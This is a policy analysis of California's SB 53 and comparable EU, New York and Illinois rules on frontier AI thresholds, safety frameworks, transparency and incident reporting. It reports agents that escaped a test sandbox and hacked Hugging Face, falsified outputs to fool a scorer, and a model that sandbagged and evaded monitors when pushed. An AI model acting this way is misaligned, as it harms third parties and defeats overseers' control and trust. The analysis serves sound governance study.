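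Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell nothing. Under SB 53 it would have to report incidents and, if it released the model, publish basic facts about it. It would not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of risk from internal use, even if it only used the model internally. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so if a company's sales jump from $400 million to $4 billion, the heavier duties don't begin until the following January.

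A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would use several tests to decide which companies it covers, including more than $500 million a year in AI research and development, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and more than 500 AI employees. It also has a test based on what a company's systems can do.

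A company knows its research budget in advance, and auditors can check the total, but they will find it harder to check how much of it is for AI. A company such as Amazon could record some AI spending as ordinary cloud infrastructure, and two laboratories could share a project so that each stays below the spending limit. Spending tests should go out of date more slowly than compute tests, because companies usually put their savings from better methods into more research. Spending tests are probably the best alternative for identifying companies, though they cannot identify which of a company's models are dangerous.

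Each state that sets its own tests for coverage adds to the work of complying. Reason Foundation, which favours limited government, argues that five or ten more state definitions would make the rules hard to follow. It wants states to use the same national and international standards.

### Measured capability

A capability test would directly measure what legislators care about. For example, a law could apply to any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, even if the model was trained with little compute.

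The developer would not know the test result until it had at least partly trained the model, so it could not plan ahead in the way SB 53's criteria favour. Someone must also choose the tests and run them properly. A developer that wants to avoid being covered by the law can test poorly, for example by giving the model bad instructions or too little time, and outside evaluators can catch this only with good access. Even honest experts may disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Tests also become outdated quickly, because a test that most new models pass no longer distinguishes frontier models from the rest.

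Pretraining loss would instead give a single number, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures and proposed limits based partly on loss. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI. His proposal was meant to pace development, but the same number could also trigger a duty to report.

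Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A law based on loss would therefore miss the training that took the model in the worked example over 10^26.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, and developers can manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities suggest. They still think a limit based on loss would be good when used alongside other measures, though not as good as other ways of pacing AI. For a reporting trigger, the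 comparison problem may matter more than manipulation, since a fixed loss threshold would treat equally capable models differently.

### Designation by a regulator

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the designation.

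This trigger is the hardest to avoid by adjusting a number. If a company stopped training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still designate the model based on its abilities. The power also goes out of date slowly, because officials can respond to a new technique without waiting for the legislature.

This flexibility creates uncertainty for companies. A start-up may not know until after it has released a model that the heavier duties apply, and it may suspect that officials are treating a competitor more leniently. Published criteria and a right to ask for reasons reduce that problem. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered" using a classified test, so the criteria are not public.

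Officials also have to know that a model exists. The EU's lower threshold helps, because providers of models above 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation, including the amount of training compute, that the Commission's AI Office can request. The duty begins when a provider puts a model on the EU market, so it does not help officials find a model that a company uses only internally outside the EU. If California gave officials the power to designate models, they would face the same problem with every model below 10^26, since SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state about them.

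## What developers must publish and file about their models

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to produce a safety framework, a transparency report on each new frontier model, and a confidential summary of risks from internal use. Of these documents, smaller frontier developers have to produce only a basic version of the transparency report.

The statute sets no format or length for any of them, so two developers can both comply while telling the public very different amounts.

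### The safety framework

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer can satisfy that wording with a detailed procedure or a general statement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, contains both.

| Subject required by SB 53 | What OpenAI wrote | Could an outsider check it? |
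|---|---|---|
| National and international standards | Standards from ISO and NIST "informed" its approach | Hardly, though its security certifications can be confirmed |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | Partly, but OpenAI judges whether a model has reached a tier |
| Mitigations | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels | No, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
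| Review before release or extensive internal use | Tests before release and a written justification for accepting the remaining risk | Only if OpenAI shares the justification |
| Use of outside assessors | OpenAI "may solicit" their input | No, because this promises nothing |
| Updates to the framework | An assessment at least every 12 months, and a public changelog within 30 days of a material update | Yes, for the changelog |
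| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, multi-factor authentication, logging, and approval by more than one person | An auditor with access could |
| Critical safety incidents | An internal response plan, and reports within the legal deadlines | Not without the plan and the incident records |
| Internal governance | Names the boards and committees that oversee material updates | Partly |
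| Risks from internal use | The framework applies to internal models "in some cases" | No |

The promises that are easiest to check add little to what the law requires. OpenAI mostly promises to meet deadlines that the statute already sets for updates.

The capability tiers are more useful. A model reaches the second tier for biological weapons if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. An evaluator could test this by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the older tools. But OpenAI does not say how large a difference counts as meaningful, and it describes its final decision as "a holistic judgment".

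OpenAI gives very little detail on two subjects, model changes and internal use. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer decides when a changed model needs a new transparency report. OpenAI gives criteria for updating its reports on models subject to the EU's AI Act, but none specifically for California. For internal use, its framework covers only risks from models getting around oversight, and it does not explain which cases count or how often OpenAI assesses them.

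Other companies' frameworks have similar weaknesses. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks than before. It still described them as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or clarity about who makes decisions.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

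SB 53 makes a company's published framework binding, so the state can enforce technical details that a legislature could not write or keep current. A company knows how it stores its model weights and which tests have become too easy for its models. Its framework can also cover dangers that SB 53 does not mention, as Anthropic's compliance framework does with sabotage by AI systems.

The drawback is that a company takes on more legal risk by promising more. Suppose one developer promises to give outside testers 20 days with every new model, and another promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate. Both then rush a release, and the first gives its testers 15 days while the second uses no testers at all. The first has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million, but the second has complied with the law despite doing less for safety.

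A developer can also leave out any promise to halt work on a model that is too risky, because SB 53's ten subjects do not specifically include such a promise. METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025 and found that nine contained conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight for halting its development.

OpenAI's documents fit this incentive. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designates as its framework under SB 53, describes its biological tiers in almost the same words but does not contain that rule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites the Preparedness Framework as the reason the company needed safeguards even for internal use of the model, its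 first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Because the designated framework leaves this requirement out, the state probably could not penalise OpenAI simply for breaking the rule.

Another reason for OpenAI to keep two documents is that the voluntary one does not depend on a legal compute threshold, so it can cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company still can't freely lie about its voluntary policy, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The $1 million penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so it should not by itself lead the company to promise less. But a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, and a company can avoid that risk by writing "may" instead of "will". A legislature that wants firm promises on a subject will therefore probably have to set a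 minimum itself.

### The transparency report

The basic transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish, contains seven facts:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

These disclosures could fit on half a page, and they don't show whether the model is dangerous. Large frontier developers must also publish risk summaries, which are more informative. But the summaries cover only the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, so they reveal little if the framework is weak.

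The developer does not have to publish the tests themselves. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists testing disclosure among the requirements that lawmakers removed when they turned SB 1047 into a milder bill. A reader may therefore learn that a model passed an assessment but not enough to repeat it.

OpenAI's system card for Astra goes well beyond the minimum. It gives the release date, 3 September 2026, and reports the Critical rating for cyberattacks, the kind of result that SB 53 requires large developers to summarise. It names Gray Swan, an outside company that helped test whether hidden instructions in documents or websites could hijack the model. It also lists steps OpenAI took to protect the model, such as encrypting saved versions and monitoring the model whenever it used tools.

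The card also includes unfavorable findings. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These findings give evaluators and regulators reason to rely less on monitoring, one of OpenAI's main safeguards.

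However, a precise figure can be hard to check. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that used hidden instructions in one set of tests, up from 96.23% for the earlier model, a roughly 18-fold drop in the failure rate. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, so an outsider would need access to GPT-Red to repeat the test.

On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had configured incorrectly. It recorded the correction in a public changelog. SB 53 requires a developer to explain material changes to its framework, but it has no similar rule for corrections to a transparency report.

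Some system cards give an overall risk rating as well as individual test results. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised a risk level from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can follow such a rating from one model to the next without understanding every test. But the rating is Anthropic's own judgement, and SB 53 does not require other developers to use the same scale.

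### What the EU, New York and Illinois add

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company also writes a safety framework and a report on each model, but it sends them to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI treats the European model report and the Californian transparency report as the same document. The European requirements are stricter in several ways.

SB 53 lets a developer describe its thresholds in whatever terms it likes. According to METR, the Code requires measurable tiers for each type of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company should therefore always have decided in advance what the next warning sign is.

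The May 2026 version of OpenAI's public framework may not meet that condition for cyberattacks. It has three tiers, and a model is in the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI describes Astra's abilities in very similar terms. If Astra is in the third tier, the public framework has no higher one. For harmful manipulation, which the Code also covers, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and lists no tiers. But the public document is only a summary of OpenAI's European framework, and the full version may contain the missing tiers. Outsiders cannot tell, which is a drawback of sending the more demanding document only to regulators.

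The Code is also stricter about outside testing. SB 53 requires a large developer to state how far third parties were involved, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. Companies that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model, unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier model, or safer. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release. These standards became enforceable in August 2026. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

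Developers can also update a model report after release. OpenAI plans to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It need not update a report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a stronger model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. California requires a transparency report only when a company releases a new or substantially modified model, so a report can become outdated as people find new ways to use an existing model.

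When frameworks are public, as in California, outsiders can compare them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, assessed twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in AI and other industries.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, but Kodama and Chen write that it requires more detailed frameworks, and Charnock and colleagues note that it also requires confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors, who could check promises that other outsiders can't, such as those about who approves access to model weights, but an audit won't help much where the company has promised only that it "may" do something.

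### Models at work before release

Suppose a developer gives a new model to its own engineers on 1 February and releases it on 1 July. The engineers use it to write code, run experiments and check the training of its successor. SB 53 requires the developer to have a framework that covers internal use from the start, and to send summaries of any risk assessments to the state, probably at the end of March and June. The public report on the model is not due until its release in July, after five months of internal use.

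Letting outsiders test the model during those months would not make the public report due any sooner, because SB 53 does not count access as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A small commercial release does count, because the company is making the model available to third parties for use. OpenAI therefore could not wait for Astra's wider launch to publish its report when it first gave the model to a limited set of organisations.

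AI models can have serious consequences even when they are used only inside the company that develops them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. A supervising model that made mistakes or deliberately misbehaved could have passed problems on to Astra before anyone outside the company used it. Charnock and colleagues warn that internal models could also manipulate safety research or put exploitable flaws into a company's code.

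SB 53 covers these dangers only loosely. The framework must describe how a developer reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the statute does not define that word. Each quarter, the developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so what the state receives depends on how often and how thoroughly the developer's own framework requires those assessments. The EU's Code is more specific on one point, requiring a model report to describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If the Code covers the models that supervised Astra, OpenAI's reports on them should mention that work, though the public may never see that disclosure.

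Charnock and colleagues have proposed a fuller list of what companies should share. They count a model as internally deployed if a company uses it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. Earlier papers counted only models that no outsider could use. The broader definition is better for this purpose because a model with access to a company's training code can damage it whether or not the public can also use the model.

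Their proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and software engineering, and how internal models differ from public ones | Outsiders can spot a sudden jump before release | Competitors learn about the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks models do, how long they work without human steering, and how many of their changes experts review | Outsiders can judge how much harm an internal failure could do | The company reveals its working methods and may attract criticism |
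| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitors | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, and how staff report problems | Outsiders can see whether anyone is in charge of the risks | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or point to a competitor with weaker rules |

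Sharing safety mitigations has the best-documented benefit. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Full publication would also be more dangerous for this category than for any other. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that companies can usually describe in public how they train a model to behave well, but should give details of the systems that catch bad behaviour only to trusted evaluators or regulators.

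The internal deployment section of Astra's system card describes monitoring that can alert a human to stop the model's work, tests that Astra had to pass before internal use, and an initial period of restricted access. OpenAI added some of these controls after its agents attacked the AI model hosting site Hugging Face in July. But the section does not give the length of the restricted period, the number of staff with access, or how long Astra worked without human steering. It mentions that staff used Astra as a coding agent but not what share of OpenAI's research Astra did. SB 53 does not clearly require OpenAI to publish any of the missing information.

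Because the full list would be a lot of work, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four disclosures:

- what worrying behaviour the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safety mitigations are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

A company could answer the first three with general statements like those in OpenAI's framework. The fourth is the easiest to check because it requires a number, but the share alone could mislead. Suppose experts review 90% of 10,000 changes in one quarter, then 90% of 50,000 changes made by AI agents in the next. The share stays the same, but the number of unreviewed changes grows from 1,000 to 5,000. Companies should report both the share and the number of unreviewed changes. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this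 information may expose gaps in oversight and might have to stay in private reports.

They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. A fixed deadline is easy to enforce, and the second condition would cover a big change that happens just after a report. But that condition relies on the company to notice the change and decide that it is significant. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal by Delaney and others that would make reporting less of a burden. A company would write a full report after a major jump in capability or risk, and a short one if its earlier safety argument still held.

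Charnock and colleagues also recognise that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later embarrass them. This seems too optimistic for confidential reports on models that nobody outside can test. A company could understate a risk for months, and the record would matter only if someone later found evidence that contradicted it. Outside access is a better safeguard. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, but SB 53 does not require them to do so again.

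### How far AI research is automated

The use of internal models to build better models deserves separate reporting. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade control, but it does not name the automation of AI research. A company could go from doing 10% of its research with AI to 90% without having to tell the state, unless its risk assessments covered the change. OpenAI's framework includes self-improvement under loss of control, but other developers can choose differently.

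Several measures could show how fast companies are automating AI R&D. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on the 2026 paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* by Chan and others, suggest that companies track how much computing power and staff time they shift to internal AI work. They also recommend publishing scores on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. These tests may already be too easy for the strongest models, so the scores will become less useful. Figures on how long models work without steering and how many of their changes go unreviewed should stay informative for longer, because they describe what a company does in practice.

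Companies already publish some evidence voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, an earlier model. That figure does not measure how much of the work people still checked, and it is hard to compare with other companies' figures unless they measure productivity the same way.

Anthropic has proposed making some of this reporting compulsory. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the plan, which lists four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development. Developers would have to test their models and publish summaries of the results. Naming automated research and development in law would stop companies from leaving it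 out of their assessments. But a test measures what a model *can* do, and a developer could automate most of its research with a model whose score has barely changed. A useful law would also require developers to tell regulators how much of their research they have automated.

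## Reporting incidents

A safety framework can cover only the dangers its developer has thought of. Legislators added incident reporting so that governments would also learn of incidents developers did not foresee. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the aim is to track severe or high-risk events and deal with them promptly.

For incident reporting to work, the developer has to notice the event, decide that it meets the legal definition, and file a useful report before the deadline. The agency then has to judge how serious the event is and pass the lessons to people who can act on them. The first big test of the reporting system under California's SB 53 came in July 2026, and the state learned of the event from public announcements.

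### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to test their full hacking ability. Agents running on the models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find ways of passing the test. No human told them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

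The order of events matters for the reporting deadlines:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage. It fixes some weaknesses and resumes testing.
- **9–13 July:** The agents attack outside systems, including Hugging Face's.
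- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects that activity to the attack on Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He also acknowledged that the public knew about this and similar incidents because companies had chosen to disclose them (CalMatters hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

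### Noticing the event

Incident reporting depends on developers noticing incidents. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for monitoring. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so poor monitoring can delay it.

OpenAI had evidence of trouble about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI says it discovered the loss of control through its own alert on 19 July, whereas the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claimed to have learned of it from Hugging Face.

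Anthropic found its first three cases of unauthorised access only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its logs. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that Claude had not broken out of a test environment. An outside evaluator had left an internet connection open, although Claude had been told there was none. Claude then used basic techniques to enter the systems of three real organisations whose names resembled those of the test targets.

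Outsiders sometimes notice an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Members of the public can report incidents through the same online portal as developers, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

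Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents remain undisclosed. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain a model, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had none. Meta has since disclosed one.

### Deciding whether the event counts

SB 53 requires reports only of critical safety incidents. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, defines four kinds:

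| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not, because the harm was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
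| A frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The attack met only part of SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents evaded the company's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and both are on the law's list of dangerous conduct. But a catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the attack caused nothing on that scale.

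Deception is the only category that does not require harm, and it is the hardest to apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) splits the category into three tests and finds each one uncertain.

Their first test is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. However, the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI could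 argue that cheating a scorer does not subvert the company's monitoring, but the state could reply that staff also rely on transcripts to see what agents have done.

SB 53's evaluation exception is easier to interpret, and it probably would not have excused OpenAI from reporting. The exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better.

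Arnold and Llerena think the hardest test to meet is whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk, because the attack did little damage and was far from causing mass casualties. The best counterargument comes from OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Such actions are close to the conduct SB 53 lists. But the statute ties the increased risk to the model's deception, and the falsified outputs that investigators found were easy to spot.

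The state's conclusion was therefore defensible, but it came 16 days before the METR and Redwood report. To apply the deception category properly on 10 August, an official would have needed evidence which outside investigators were still analysing. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting is supposed to produce such evidence, so a law should not require a company to have it before the duty to report begins. Four months later, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan still considered it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had been reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

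All four categories also require a frontier model. OpenAI has described the internal model behind most of the attack only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders cannot check whether it exceeded 10^26 operations. Guru told legislators that one of Anthropic's incidents involved a model below the frontier. SB 53 would have encouraged but not required a report on that incident, regardless of the damage. Anthropic's other incidents fit the definitions even less well than OpenAI's did, because nobody was hurt and Claude used a connection that someone had left open.

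The categories are difficult enough that the legislature's staff simplified them in the background paper for the August hearing. The paper describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception.

### The same attack under other laws

The New York and Illinois laws were not in force in July. Even if they had been, the July event probably would not have qualified as a critical safety incident, because both states define the term exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York's shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, since it applies only to events that qualify.

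The EU's definition is wider. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property and serious cybersecurity breaches. There is no minimum number of deaths. A multi-day intrusion into another company's servers fits the description of a serious breach well.

It is less clear that the EU's rules covered the model. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased model drove most of the attack. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it, and OpenAI reports that its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The EU therefore had a stronger claim to a report on GPT-5.6 Sol's part than on the rest. The European Commission has been making inquiries about the incidents, but in July it could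 not yet fine anyone under these rules.

### Deadlines, and what starts the clock

The four regimes set very different deadlines:

| Law or code | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and SB 315 (Illinois) | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 and SB 315 | Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
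| RAISE Act | Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

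The EU allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack. An attack can spread to other systems within hours, whereas it can take days to establish that a model contributed to someone's death.

A short deadline does little to speed up reporting if it starts late. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer could read this as the day it noticed something odd, or as the day its lawyers concluded that the event met the definition. The Assembly's analysis of the bill counts the 15 days from the incident itself, but the statute's wording prevails. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office described New York's 72 hours as running from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, a company that takes a month to decide can still file on time. The EU's reporting period starts when a company becomes aware, or reasonably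 suspects, that its model was involved.

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. If all these rules had covered the attack and the reporting periods had started that day, New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the EU's 25 July and California's 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before all three, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. The delay that mattered was the week between the end of the attack and the day OpenAI made the connection.

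The 24-hour rules would not have applied either, since they cover threats to people, not to computer systems. The agents averaged more than 3,500 actions a day, so even a report within 24 hours might have come too late to stop much of the attack.

Fast reporting can also take staff away from stopping the harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, then a full report once the event is over or when officials ask for one. The EU's Code already works roughly this way. A company files an initial report, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

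### What goes in the report

SB 53 requires the reporting form to have four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI could have filled in most of the form with two sentences, one saying that agents in an internal test entered another company's systems between 9 and 13 July, and the other that OpenAI had stopped the test. By comparison, OpenAI's account, published in August, was 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood's analysis was 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

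SB 53 requires only a short report within 15 days, which a company can complete before it understands everything about the incident. Nobody could have written 91 pages in that time, but the law never requires a fuller report later either. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, and the statute's section on incidents gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand one.

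Arnold and Llerena say a useful report would need to cover how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and which safeguards were switched off. It should also give the time between the breach and its detection, and any earlier warning signs. These details affect how worried anyone should be. Other developers can fix their own environments if the problem was poor construction, but if the agents escaped a well-built environment, the whole industry may need to change how it tests models.

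Even the long reports left out some of the most important answers. METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour, but not how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asking what OpenAI knew and when. A mandatory form could require companies to disclose that information.

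SB 53's section on incidents also does not require a developer to warn the victim. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face, but a less cooperative company could report to the state without telling the victim.

### What the agency does with it

A report is useful only if someone reads it and can tell whether it is urgent. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review every report a developer submits, but sets no deadline for the review and no criteria for ranking incidents. Singer and colleagues list triage, or sorting reports by urgency, among California's early design choices.

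In August, more than seven months after the law took effect, Snow told legislators that California's cybersecurity centre was still establishing standard procedures for responding to AI incidents. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived through the portal, Snow said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number.

Under the 24-hour rule, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, so the most urgent reports may not reach the office first. Telling the police makes sense if a model is helping someone plan a murder, but a local police department may not know what to do about an AI agent attacking a hospital's computers from servers in another state.

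The office may, but does not have to, pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena warn that a report kept inside a state agency with little authority costs almost as much to produce as one that officials share, but does far less good. They suggest sending information about national security to federal agencies, which have more expertise, and warning vulnerable companies directly when an incident exposes a software flaw.

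From January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Such a report could reveal a trend if it covered hundreds of incidents. But with a handful of developers and perhaps two or three incidents, officials would have to remove so much detail to hide a company's identity that little of use might remain. The first report need not include the attack on Hugging Face, because the state decided that it did not qualify as a critical safety incident.

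Public disclosure spread the lesson much faster. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July gave Anthropic a reason to search its logs, and Anthropic published its first three cases nine days later. If OpenAI had told only the state, and the state had waited for its annual report, Anthropic might not have looked until 2027.

### Near misses

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew that had not heard about the earlier flight made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

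The US government responded by starting the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it confidential reports of mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA removes names, warns airlines and officials about hazards, and puts reports in a public database. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

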